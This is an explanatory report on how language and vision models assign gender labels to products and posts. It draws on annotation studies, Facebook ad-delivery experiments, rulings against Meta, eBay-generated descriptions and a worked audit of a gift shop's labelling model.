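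People seem to agree more about what is feminine than about what is masculine. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), three annotators judged gender stereotyping in pairs of stories written by models. In both English and Hindi, they agreed more often about the stories with a female character.

In the largest of these studies, *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) collected 316 descriptions that contain no gender word, such as "a chiseled jawline". They had 304 Americans rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had that feature. Each participant rated a given description for only one gender. Participants rated one gender significantly higher than the others for 53% of the descriptions. Their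 ratings were most consistent for women and least consistent for non-binary people.

Deleting "men's" from a listing may not make it neutral if the text still mentions broad shoulders. The study also supports asking about each gender separately, because the correlation between ratings for women and ratings for men was only −0.16, where −1 would mean perfect opposites. For descriptions from novels, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.27, so some features seem likely for both men and women.

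### Language models as annotators

Researchers now often use language models in place of human annotators. Wan, Lin and Kreiss asked 16 models the same questions as human raters. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, and the worst, GPT-OSS-20B, had 0.17. The models matched people less well for men than for women. They also gave more ratings in the middle of the scale, from 3 to 5, while people used the extremes more. A shop that labelled only items rated 6 or 7 would therefore get fewer gender labels from a model than from people.

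Some models also declined to answer, mostly when the question was about non-binary people. These refusals were concentrated in Gemini 3 Flash and in open models further trained to follow instructions. A typical objection was that non-binary people can have any eye shape, which is equally true of men and women. Some of these models objected but still gave a rating of 1, the lowest on the scale. A database that stores only the number would record that non-binary people are very unlikely to have that feature, which is nearly the opposite of the objection.

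On simpler tasks, models' labels are closer to people's. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to label the main character in generated stories as male, female, non-binary or unknown. Two people who labelled 160 of the stories as a check agreed on 83% of them, with a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.73. Adding the model as a third annotator lowered kappa to 0.60, so the model's labels matched the people's somewhat less than the two people's labels matched each other.

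Similar categories are harder for models to tell apart. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) used GPT and Grok to sort comments into neutral, misogynistic and stereotyped. Both did better when the last two categories were merged, so some of their errors came from confusing hostility towards women with generalisations about them. Their agreement with the dataset's final labels was high, but this may be partly because they helped to build the dataset.

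## What models read from images

Most product listings and many posts include a picture, which a vision-language model can use to assign a gender label. The possible cues are any person in the picture, the colour and shape of the product, and the setting, meaning the background and any other objects. Most experiments on such cues use photos of people, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model would label a product such as a sweatshirt.

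### From picture to label

A vision-language model first cuts the picture into small squares called patches. For example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model turns each patch into a vector and processes these vectors through the same layers as the words of the prompt. It then computes a probability for each possible next word, such as "male", "female" or "unisex". The model can use patches that don't show the product, so the face of a person wearing a sweatshirt can also influence the sweatshirt's label.

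Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, measured the gender associations of individual image patches. They converted each patch's vector into a form comparable with words, then found the 20 closest words in a list of male terms, such as "father", and female terms, such as "mother". Each female word counts as +1 and each male word as −1, and the patch's score is the average. With 14 male and 6 female words, the score would be (6 − 14) / 20 = −0.4.

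They applied this to pictures of the same kitchen with nobody in it, with a man, with a woman and with both. The empty kitchen scored close to zero, and ten pictures without people averaged +0.001. Adding a man produced a cluster of male-leaning patches where he stood, and adding a woman produced a female-leaning cluster. By this measure, a visible person is a far stronger gender cue than the room.

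### One sweatshirt, three photos

Suppose a manufacturer sells a grey sweatshirt as unisex, and three shops photograph it differently:

| Photo | Depicted gender | Audience gender | Label from a model that follows the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a man | Male | Unisex | Male |
| On a woman | Female | Unisex | Female |
| On a plain background | None | Unisex | Depends on colour, shape and text |

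The product is the same each time, so the label should be too. A model that labels the first photo "male" has correctly identified the depicted gender but wrongly used it as the audience gender.

Training can encourage this mistake. A shop might have 45 men's garments photographed on men, 45 women's garments photographed on women, and 10 unisex garments photographed on one or the other. A classifier that uses only the person's apparent gender would get 90% of the labels right and every unisex garment wrong. The person is a useful cue there because sellers usually pick someone from the intended audience. The cue can be much weaker for products other than clothing, as it was for Amazon electronics.

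### When the person's gender is unclear

In product photos, shops often crop out the head or use a mannequin. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested a similar case with generated pictures of faceless or obscured people at work. The pictures covered 15 occupations, mostly with 60 pictures each, and an annotator removed any with visible signs of gender. The researchers gave the rest to four public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

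When the prompt asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, usually by calling the person a man. The results changed when the prompt asked for a one-word guess, male or female:

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" answers across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 82% to 88% |
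| Waiter | 70% | 98% to 100% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% to 58% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72% to 97% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% to 97% |

Base rates cannot explain this, because models that followed the share of women in each job would have answered "female" for hairdressers. One model's written reasoning about a florist included the fact that people associate flower shops with women, but the model still answered "male". The models consistently answered "female" only for makeup artists. However, the image generator may have made some bodies look male, which a single annotator could miss.

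The models' internal associations did not always match their answers. For babysitters, the patches leaned female, but the models mostly answered "male". On average, the female signal peaked around the middle layers and weakened before the output, while the male signal kept growing.

This suggests that shops should include "unisex" among the possible answers. A model that must choose between male and female for a sweatshirt on a mannequin might also default to "male", though this experiment did not include products. With a neutral option, a model can instead choose neutral too often, as GPT-4o did on Note-Gender.

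### Colour, objects and setting

Even a picture's average colour contains some information about the gender of the people in it. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers to tell apart photos of people labelled male and female, each time using only part of the picture. They used COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photos. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen "female" photo as more female than a randomly chosen "male" one, so guessing gives 50%. These are the results for COCO:

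| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% |
| Background, with the person's shape blacked out | 79.6% |
| List of objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| Person's silhouette only | 74.8% |
| Background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| Average red, green and blue values | 58.0% |

The colour result probably reflects how people took the photos. Many of the men were on grassy sports fields, while many of the women were in close-ups. The objects most strongly associated with men included skateboards, ties and snowboards, and those associated with women included hair driers, handbags and teddy bears. All of these are products, so a model could associate a skateboard listing with men even when no one is in the photo.

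Meister and colleagues conclude that predicting "gender" from a picture is close to incoherent, because the classifier may instead be predicting who is likely to hold an umbrella or be running. A classifier might likewise label a product "male" only because someone photographed it on grass.

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) found similar patterns in four photo collections that researchers use to test models for gender bias. With equal numbers of men and women, classifiers predicted the gender label correctly 71% to 81% of the time from a list of objects, 58% to 66% from the background and 56% to 68% from colour. Lighting alone barely helped in three of the four collections.

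These results show that the cues exist but do not show that a particular vision-language model uses them. The kitchen test suggests that an empty room has little effect, but it covered only ten pictures without people and measured only closeness to gendered words. Hirota and colleagues tested more directly whether models use the cues by changing the photos slightly and asking models questions such as whether the person could become a salesperson. They measured the gap between men and women in how often a model answered "yes". Slightly blurring the background changed this gap by 166% for one model on COCO photos, and hiding 10% of the objects changed it by 41% for another model on a different collection. Large colour changes had a moderate effect (21% in one case).

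These percentages are relative to the original gap, so a large percentage can mean a small change. If men got "yes" 2 percentage points more often than women, a 166% change in that gap would be 3.3 points. Still, in one published example background blur changed the answer from "no" to "yes", though it has nothing to do with whether someone could work in sales.

Colour is the cue most likely to matter for a product on a plain background. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed the clothing in their pictures from blue to pink, the models' internal association with men became substantially weaker. This does not establish how often the models' answers would change. The word "pink" was already a cue for women in the how-to guides. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), language models produced names in response to colours in Persian and English, and the share of female names for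 pink and purple was often close to 100%. A pink product photo could add to the effect of the word "pink" in a listing.

### Adding a picture to the text

A picture may add more evidence for one gender than for the other. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, studied this in CLIP, which turns both pictures and captions into vectors. They calculated how strongly each position in a vector, or feature, responds to pictures rather than text:

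R = average of |picture value| / (|picture value| + |text value|)

If a feature has a value of 0.6 for a picture and 0.2 for its caption, the fraction is 0.75. Features with an R well above the average count as image features, and those with an R well below it count as text features.

The researchers then set some features to zero and measured how much less accurately gender could be identified from the rest. Removing image features from pictures lowered accuracy by about 18% for women and 6% for men. Removing text features from captions lowered it by about 29% for men and 7% for women. In this data, pictures seem to contain more cues that someone is female, and captions more cues that someone is male. The pictures of women for which image features mattered most showed details such as a backless skirt or hair accessories. The captions of men for which text features mattered most contained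 words such as "football" and "basketball".

If the same held for products, adding photos to a text-only system would mostly strengthen the evidence for "female". I consider this a guess because Yan and colleagues chose their pictures with a gender classifier made for fashion images, which probably favoured people who look conventionally male or female. They also tested only CLIP-type models, and they removed features from pictures and captions separately, whereas a shop would combine the two.

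A shop needs a simpler comparison, which labels the same products from the text alone, then again with the photo added, and counts how many labels change and in which direction. None of the experiments described here did this for products or posts. The two versions of Note-Gender are not matched closely enough to provide this comparison.

### Example pictures in the prompt

Developers often put a few solved examples in a prompt to show a model what they want, a technique called in-context learning. The gender of the people in those examples can affect the model's answers. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave six models up to eight examples each. The examples showed only men, only women, equal numbers of both or a random selection.

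One task gave the models a picture of a person at work and had them choose "his" or "her" in a phrase like "the doctor and his stethoscope". Without examples, MiniCPM's error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples showing women, its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men. In a version with two people in the picture, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women after male examples and 9.7% after female ones.

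The effect on captions was much smaller. Phi-3.5-vision started with almost no gap between men and women. Eight male examples made its error rate about 1.9 points higher for women than for men, and eight female examples made it 2.1 points higher for men. When three of the models answered general questions about pictures, the gender of the examples made no consistent difference.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that examples affect gender bias only when the answer itself contains gendered words. Gender labels are gendered words, so the examples in a prompt for labelling products could well bias the labels. But the examples also included text, and a model whose prompt contains "his" eight times may repeat it. No setting paired a picture of a man with text about a woman, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the pictures from that of the text.

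Choosing examples that resemble the new picture did not help. The pool of caption examples was two-thirds male, and the automatic selection picked too many men. For Phi-3.5-vision, this produced slightly more bias against women than using only male examples. A shop that prompts a model with its most similar existing products could have the same problem. For a new hoodie, the examples would be old hoodies, mostly worn by men if the shop usually photographs them that way.

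### Google drops "man" and "woman"

Google's Cloud Vision service, which labels the contents of images, used to label people as "man" or "woman". On 19 February 2020 it switched to labels such as "person", according to Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*. Google said it made the change because "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance", and cited its principle of avoiding unfair bias.

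In VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, a researcher at the University of Colorado, welcomed the change but suggested that Google wanted to set itself apart from competitors. Scheuerman (2019) had examined ten commercial services and tested five of them on Instagram photos whose owners had stated their own gender. According to VentureBeat, the services were more than 95% accurate for men and women who are not trans, but they misidentified trans men as women 38% of the time and were wrong about everyone who had no gender identity. Others wanted Google to go further, including the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock, who argued in the Berkman Klein Center's *Microsoft, IBM, and Amazon are under pressure to drop gender labels* (2020) that all tags on people should be "opt-in, consensual, and revokable".

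The associations behind the two words remained after their removal. *Researchers discover evidence of gender bias in major computer vision APIs* (Wiggers, August 2020) describes a test in which data scientists at the marketing agency Wunderman Thompson gave services from Google, Microsoft and IBM self-portraits of people in face masks. The services more often mistook masks on women for "duct tape" or "fashion accessories", and masks on men for "beards" or "facial hair". Much as in the sweatshirt problem, the wearer's gender changed how the software described the object.

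Google's release notes through December 2024 show no reversal of the decision. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove gender prediction from its face-analysis service, and existing customers had until June 2023 to stop using the feature. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* lists stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services as risks. Its separate service for describing pictures lets users choose between captions such as "a man and a woman sitting on a bench" and "two people sitting on a bench". In its *Image Analysis transparency note*, Microsoft advises against using that service to classify gender and acknowledges that it has occasionally returned wrong gender labels.

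Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, still lists gender among the attributes that its Rekognition service can return for a face. The prediction is always male or female, and AWS warns that it describes appearance, not identity, so a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings might be labeled female. If a shop copied that prediction into a product's gender field, a sweatshirt's label could depend on whether the person in the photo wore a wig.

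## What happens once content is labelled

A gender label affects people only when software acts on it, so the harm from a wrong label depends on its use. Suppose a shop has labelled a grey sweatshirt male. If the shop uses the label only to choose a size chart, a woman who wants the sweatshirt has to convert her size. If the shop uses the label to leave the sweatshirt out of her recommendations, she may never find out that it exists. If a model uses the label to write the product description, it may describe the sweatshirt as made for rugged men.

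The last two are different harms. In the first, people see less of something they could have used, such as a product or a job advert. In the second, a shop or platform portrays people or products in a stereotyped way. Either can happen without the other. For example, a shop can hide a neutrally described camping stove from women, or show everybody a microwave described as a present for mothers. The first harm is harder to complain about because people aren't told what a website did not show them.

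### Recommendations and search

The strictest way to use a label is to require a match, as in Walmart's patent application, where the page recommends items with the same label as the one a shopper picked. Such a rule ignores the probability behind the label, so it excludes a hoodie that the model rated 51% likely to be male from a woman's recommendations, just as it excludes one rated 99% likely.

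Search filters also work this way, and their errors can affect one group more than another. The invented confusion matrix at the start had ten unisex garments, of which the model labelled six male and two female. If the men's and women's filters both include unisex items, a shopper who filters for women's clothes misses six of the ten, while one who filters for men's clothes misses two. Similarly, in the shop with 1,000 backpacks, 900 had no gender in the title. If a classifier labels most of those 900 female, a search filtered for boys' backpacks will leave most of them out.

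A search engine can also use the label as one of many signals for ranking products, so shoppers can still find a low-ranked product if they scroll far enough. Amifa Raj and Michael Ekstrand found gender stereotypes in both the suggested searches and the results that several shopping sites gave for children's products.

### How a label can seem to prove itself

A gender label affects who gets the chance to click on a post or product. Platforms learn from those clicks, so they may not get the evidence they need to correct a bad label.

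Suppose that 6% of men and 5% of women would click a post about a camping stove if they saw it. A platform that ignores gender shows it to 500 men and 500 women. One that has labelled the post male shows it to 900 men and 100 women. The last row of the table is for a different post, which 5% of both men and women would click:

| Post and label | Men shown | Women shown | Clicks by men | Clicks by women | Men's share of clicks |
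|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camping stove, no label | 500 | 500 | 30 | 25 | 55% |
| Camping stove, labelled male | 900 | 100 | 54 | 5 | 92% |
| Equally appealing post, labelled male | 900 | 100 | 45 | 5 | 90% |

Men made 54 of the 59 clicks on the labelled stove, or 92%, mostly because of whom the platform chose to show it to. Anyone who looks only at the clicks will conclude that the label was right. Even in the last row, where men and women are equally interested, the label appears correct nine times out of ten.

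This gains the platform only four clicks (59 instead of 55), but 400 fewer women see the post, including 20 who would have clicked it.

The gap can also grow. If the platform divides the next 1,000 viewings in proportion to the clicks so far, it shows the stove to about 915 men and 85 women, and men's share of the new clicks rises to 93%. Each round multiplies the ratio of male to female viewers by 6/5. Without the label, a platform that followed this rule from an even start would need about 12 rounds to reach the ratio of nine men to every woman that the label produces immediately.

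As with likes on Xiaohongshu, click rates are a fairer guide than click counts. Here the rates are 6% for men and 5% for women, but the women's rate is uncertain because the platform showed the post to so few of them. Five clicks from 100 women are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, so the platform could not rule out that women like the stove more than men do.

These numbers are invented, and real systems use many more signals than gender. Advertising provides the best evidence on whether platforms' software sends content to men or women because of what is in it.

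### How Facebook chooses who sees an advert

Anyone can buy an advert on Facebook, and the company reports how many men and women saw it, so researchers can run experiments without access to the software. An advertiser first chooses a target audience, such as all adults in the United States. Facebook then decides which of those people will see the advert. It holds an automatic auction whenever it has a space to fill, and Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, give the formula for each advert's value in that auction:

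total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is Facebook's machine-learning prediction of how likely a particular user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad.

An auction can turn a small predicted difference into a large one. If the camping-stove advertiser bids $1 per click, its advert is worth 6 cents when the user is a man and 5 cents when the user is a woman, leaving ad quality aside. If the best competing advert is always worth 5.5 cents, the stove advert wins every auction for a man and none for a woman. Real competitors' values vary between auctions, so the split would be less extreme, but it could still be far larger than the difference in interest.

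For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts to test who would see them. In one experiment they advertised bodybuilding and cosmetics with the same budget and to the same kind of audience, without targeting either gender. On average, men made up more than 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding advert, and women made up more than 90% of those who saw the cosmetics advert.

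The researchers then removed parts of the adverts to find out which ones mattered. Adverts with only a link and a blank picture reached audiences that were 48% men for bodybuilding and 40% men for cosmetics. Adding the text and headline made little difference, but adding the picture brought back nearly the whole gap. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after about six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour. Neither men nor women had significantly changed how often they clicked, so users' reactions do not explain the reversal.

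In another experiment, Ali and colleagues took five pictures that they expected to interest men and five that they expected to interest women, then made copies that were 98% transparent. On Facebook these copies looked like white squares, but the files still contained the original pictures. When the target audience was all adults in the United States, the "masculine" pictures reached an audience that was about 60% men and the "feminine" ones an audience that was about 45% men, whether or not the pictures were visible. Since people who were shown the transparent copies saw only white squares, software must have analysed the files.

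This has nearly the same effect as a gender label, but it doesn't prove that Facebook stores one. The software could predict which users will click directly from the picture, and that would be enough to produce these audiences. A platform that deleted every gender label from its database could therefore still sort content by gender.

An advert's audience can also lean towards one gender for reasons unrelated to its content. Ali and colleagues ran identical adverts with different daily budgets. Those with very low budgets reached audiences of more than 55% men, while those with high budgets reached audiences of less than 45% men. A likely explanation is that other advertisers compete harder to reach women, so low-budget adverts lose those auctions. A shop that labelled its products by the audience of its lowest-budget adverts would label too many of them male.

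### The person in the picture

A model that labels a sweatshirt by the person wearing it relies on the crude assumption that pictures of men interest men and pictures of women interest women. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether Facebook's software behaves as if this were true. They ran 200 adverts that differed only in their stock photo. The photos showed Black and white people, male and female, from children to the elderly.

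Overall, adverts showing women and girls reached an audience that was 50.5% women, compared with 53.2% for adverts showing men and boys. Pictures of children went more to women (59.4%), while pictures of teenage girls went mostly to men (about 57%). Men over 55 saw a disproportionate number of adverts showing younger women, which helps explain why pictures of women did not go mainly to women.

When Kaplan and colleagues excluded users older than their mid-forties, however, a picture of a woman raised the share of women in the audience by about 8 percentage points. The increase was about 14 points in a further test with computer-generated faces, which let the researchers change a person's apparent gender while keeping the background and clothing nearly the same. If the grey sweatshirt is photographed on a woman, a platform like this might therefore show it to more young women and also to more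 older men.

Kaplan and colleagues ran job adverts for 11 occupations, using both male and female faces for each. The audiences differed clearly by occupation, but the gender of the face had no significant effect on how many women saw the advert.

Meta, which owns Facebook, responded to the study by calling the problem an industry-wide concern. "We are building technology designed to help address these issues," its spokesperson Ashley Settle told Gizmodo.

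### Job adverts and the rulings against Meta

Missing a job advert can matter much more to a person than missing an advert for a camping stove. Ali and colleagues' adverts for jobs in the lumber industry reached up to 90% men, while those for supermarket cashiers reached up to 85% women, again with identical targeting. They described these as the most extreme cases in a small set of adverts, which cannot establish how job adverts in general reach people.

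The campaign group Global Witness later found similar patterns when it advertised real vacancies on Facebook without asking it to favour either gender. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the advert for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the one for pilots. Women made up 95% of those who saw the advert for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw the one for psychologists.

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on a complaint based on separate tests by Global Witness. The group had run real job adverts in several countries, including the Netherlands, in 2022 and 2023, according to *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, a MediaLaws legal commentary by Mary Basile. The Institute found that Meta's Irish company, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had discriminated indirectly, meaning that a seemingly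 neutral rule or practice put people of one gender at a disadvantage. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute treated displaying job adverts as a service under Dutch equal-treatment law. Global Witness's research created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The Institute said Meta has a duty to monitor its software for stereotyping and counteract what it finds.

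The feedback loop played a part in the case, though the Institute did not measure it. Basile explains in MediaLaws that the software learns from users' clicks, which can reinforce stereotypes if nobody checks it. Meta acknowledged that a user's gender can be among the data the software uses. In the experiments by Ali and colleagues, the imbalance was there from the start, before users had time to react, so any learning from clicks must have come largely from earlier adverts.

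Meta declined to comment on the Dutch ruling, according to Dotto's CNN report *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. In 2023, Meta had told CNN that it restricts how advertisers can target job, housing and credit adverts, and said, "We do not allow advertisers to target these ads based on gender."

Restrictions on targeting ads by gender stop employers from deliberately excluding women, but they don't address the imbalance that Ali and colleagues and Global Witness found. Neither group had targeted by gender, and the imbalance arose when Facebook chose who saw the ads. Kaplan and colleagues argue that such restrictions can make matters worse, because an advertiser who notices that 90% of the viewers are men can no longer ask for more women.

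Base rates may explain part of the imbalance in who Meta shows the adverts to, since more men than women probably want to be mechanics. But a woman who wants such a job may never see the advert that would have revealed her interest.

France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options" (NDTV, *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*).

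The Dutch ruling is not legally binding, but a court that took up the case would have to consider it. The French watchdog issued recommendations. Both decisions concern job adverts, so they do not settle whether a shop may show a sweatshirt mainly to men. After lawsuits in the United States, Meta changed its system for job, housing and credit adverts there. Dotto quotes a Global Witness campaigner who called it "outrageous" that the company had not made the same changes everywhere.

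### Women who want fewer male viewers

Some users want their posts to reach fewer people. On Xiaohongshu, some women add a baby food hashtag to unrelated posts, such as pictures of an outfit. They expect the platform's software to treat baby food as a topic for women and keep the posts away from men, some of whom leave unwelcome comments.

The trick deliberately uses a stereotype. A model that infers a female audience from "baby food" is making the kind of assumption that critics object to, but here the assumption gives the women some privacy. This differs from the Facebook cases because the woman herself chooses to have her post reach fewer men, whereas the lumber company in an experiment like Ali's would not have asked for a male audience.

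Users cannot easily tell whether the hashtag works. They cannot see how the software uses it, and a post may get fewer rude comments only because fewer people see it. The hashtag also causes problems for others. Parents looking for advice on feeding a baby get pictures of clothes. If the software does keep baby-food posts from men, fathers who want the advice are less likely to receive it. And when mostly women see and click posts with this hashtag, their clicks will seem to confirm that baby food is a topic for women.

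The case weakens the argument that platforms should stop sorting posts by audience, because some users would lose a protection they rely on. It supports letting people choose their audience directly, through an accurately named setting, much more strongly than it supports having a model guess.

### Descriptions written by a model

The harms discussed so far concern who sees which content. When a model writes text about a product, the portrayal of gender becomes more of a concern, because a gender label in the model's instructions can shape the whole description.

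Kelly, Tahaei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Gender Bias in AI-Generated Product Descriptions*, examined this on eBay, where a model uses facts about an item, such as its title, category and size, to write a short text to help sell it. The researchers asked 20 participants to flag any of 10,000 descriptions that might be biased. The participants flagged 7,527, partly because some misunderstood the task and objected to phrases like "great for any baseball fan". GPT-4o then narrowed these to 120, which four specialists reviewed in detail.

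That step may have removed many biased descriptions. Kelly and colleagues checked 200 descriptions that GPT-4o had not flagged and found no bias, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, the 7,407 descriptions that GPT-4o removed would include about 110 biased ones, nearly as many as it kept.

The specialists' comments led to six classes of bias. Kelly and colleagues then looked for each class in the output of two models that eBay had used, GPT-3.5 and a model of its own, with 50,000 descriptions from each:

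| Class of bias | Example | eBay's model | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about body size | A size 4 dress is "a great fit for most" | 14.3% of clothing descriptions | 10.1% |
| Excluding other genders | Pyjama trousers "designed exclusively for men" | 11.4% of descriptions of clothes, shoes and accessories | 8.6% |
| Assuming a gender that the listing does not state | A beer sign for a "man cave" | 45 descriptions in 50,000 | 43 in 50,000 |
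| Emphasising different features | Boys' jeans are the "toughest", girls' are "flattering" | Found in paired tests | Found in paired tests |
| Suggesting different activities | Men's sunglasses for hiking, women's for errands | Found in paired tests | Found in paired tests |
| Different persuasion, such as "order today" | More often used for men's products | 24.2% for men's, 21.3% for women's | 27.0% for men's, 21.5% for women's |

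The body-size figures are the highest, but they count phrases such as "all bodies" and "regular-sized women" in all clothing descriptions, including men's, so they don't compare men and women. Anyone the garment does not fit may feel left out, whatever their gender. The one gender difference the specialists found was that only women's clothes tended to be described as showing off the buyer's "curves".

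The paired tests are the strongest evidence that the label itself changes the text. Kelly and colleagues took 50 products and changed only the gender in the information given to the model, for example from boys' jeans to girls' jeans. They generated 500 descriptions for each pair and removed the gendered words. A simple classifier could still tell which gender a description was for more than 90% of the time. The jeans were the same, so the difference in wording cannot come from the product. (The researchers chose the products from descriptions that the specialists had already highlighted, so an ordinary product might show a smaller effect.)

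By contrast, the models rarely added a gender when the product had none. The 45 and 43 cases are less than 0.1% of all the descriptions, though the rate among products without a gender must be somewhat higher, since many of the 50,000 had one. When the models did add a gender, they linked women with dolls and household goods, and men with tools and alcohol. The rarity of these cases suggests that much of the stereotyped wording results from the label. If a shop has a model label a plain hoodie "male" and then passes that label to a writing model, it could get a stereotyped description that it would have avoided by leaving the field empty.

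The new description could also make the label harder to correct. If it says the hoodie is tough enough for outdoor adventures, the next classifier to process the listing will pick up cues for "male" that no seller wrote. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

The difference in persuasion is harder to interpret. For GPT-3.5, calls to action such as "don't miss out" appeared 5.5 percentage points more often for men's products, a gap far too large to be chance in a sample of this size. But the comparison did not use matched pairs, so the men's and women's products may differ in other ways. Kelly and colleagues also did not measure sales. Sellers of women's products lose some business if the phrases work, but men are worse off if the phrases mainly pressure people into buying things they don't need.

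Both models are now old, and the study covers one website in English. eBay divided all its clothing between men and women, so the paired tests could not show how a model would describe a garment labelled unisex.

### Two legal rules and their limits

A gender label on a product describes a thing, whereas most privacy law protects information about people, but the two can be close. The French railway's ticket website required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame", and the association Mousse complained. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-394/23 that the company did not need a customer's title to sell a train ticket. The court found that the company did not need the title to personalise its messages either, because it could use a greeting that works for everyone.

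The ruling limits a shop's ability to make every customer state a title, which is one way it could match people with labelled products. It does not concern the label on the sweatshirt. The court also did not have to decide whether a shop may show customers more male-labelled products because they have clicked on several, which requires no title.

Since 2024, California has required department stores with at least 500 employees in the state to keep a gender-neutral section with a reasonable selection of the toys and childcare items they sell. They can also keep separate sections for boys and girls. The rule covers only physical stores, so a chain can comply with it while a model labels the same toys "boys" or "girls" online.

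## How to test a labelling system for bias

An audit compares a system's labels with labels that people have checked, and looks for errors that affect one gender more than another. The running example is an online gift shop that prompts a language model to label its products male, female or unisex. The shop and its numbers are invented.

### The procedure

Auditors should make the main decisions before they see any results, because it is easy to pick a definition afterwards that makes a system look good or bad. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, registered three hypotheses in advance and then had to report that their data supported none of them. An audit of the gift shop could go as follows:

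1. Decide which question the label answers. This shop wants to record whom the maker intended each product for.
2. Draw a random sample from each category, including products whose listings contain no gender words. The auditor picks 200 pieces of cookware, and 140 of them have no word such as "women" or "dad" in the listing. A sample of listings that all contained such words would mostly test whether the model can read.
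3. Collect reference labels from people who cannot see the model's labels or the shop's existing ones. Five annotators look at each maker's own website and packaging and answer separately. The majority answer becomes the reference label.
4. Run the system exactly as the shop does, with the same prompt, pictures, model version and list of possible answers.
5. Compare the labels that the shop would store with the reference labels.

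Small differences between the test and the shop's own set-up can change the result a lot. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give each option a probability. One task was to guess whether a girl, a boy or a non-binary child had written a phrase. For phrases with no gender cue, the model clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 59% against "boy". But when it answered "girl" or "boy", it chose "girl" 89% of the time. An auditor who looked only at the probabilities would have missed most of the imbalance. The list of options had an even larger effect. When clef-flash had to name a gender, it answered "girl" for 85% of these phrases, but when "can't tell" was on the list, it chose that every time.

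### Error rates for each label

The gift shop's model gave these labels to the 200 pieces of cookware:

| Reference label | Model answered female | Model answered male | Model answered unisex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 116 | 0 | 4 | 120 |
| Male | 12 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| Unisex | 42 | 3 | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 170 | 10 | 20 | 200 |

The first measure is the error rate, the share of items with each reference label that the model got wrong:

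error rate = 1 − recall

The error rate is 3% for female products (4 out of 120), 65% for male products (13 out of 20) and 75% for unisex products (45 out of 60). Overall accuracy is 69%. Most of the errors are towards the female label, which the model gave to 54 male or unisex products, while it mislabelled only four female ones.

The rate for male cookware is based on just 20 products, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The 77 gender questions about Xiaohongshu posts are also too few for a precise estimate. Error rates do not show which cue caused an error. Log odds ratios can suggest which words or products to look at, and WEAT can show associations in the text that a model learned from, but neither measures whether the labels are right.

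### Bias amplification

Bias amplification compares how common a label is in the model's output with how common it is in the reference data:

bias amplification = model's share of a label in a category − reference share of that label in the category

For cookware, the model's share of female labels is 85% (170/200) and the reference share is 60% (120/200), so the amplification is 25 percentage points.

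In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured bias amplification, which is how much a model exaggerates a gender imbalance in its training data. They trained a model to identify what people in photos were doing and who was doing it. Women were the cooks in about two thirds of the training photos of cooking, but the model labelled the cook as a woman in 84% of the new photos it identified as cooking. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5 percentage points.

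Their formula counts only men and women. If the auditor of the gift shop also left out unisex products, the female share of the remaining cookware would be 120/140 (86%) in the reference labels and 170/180 (94%) in the model's. Amplification would fall from 25 points to 9, because most of the model's errors were unisex products labelled as female.

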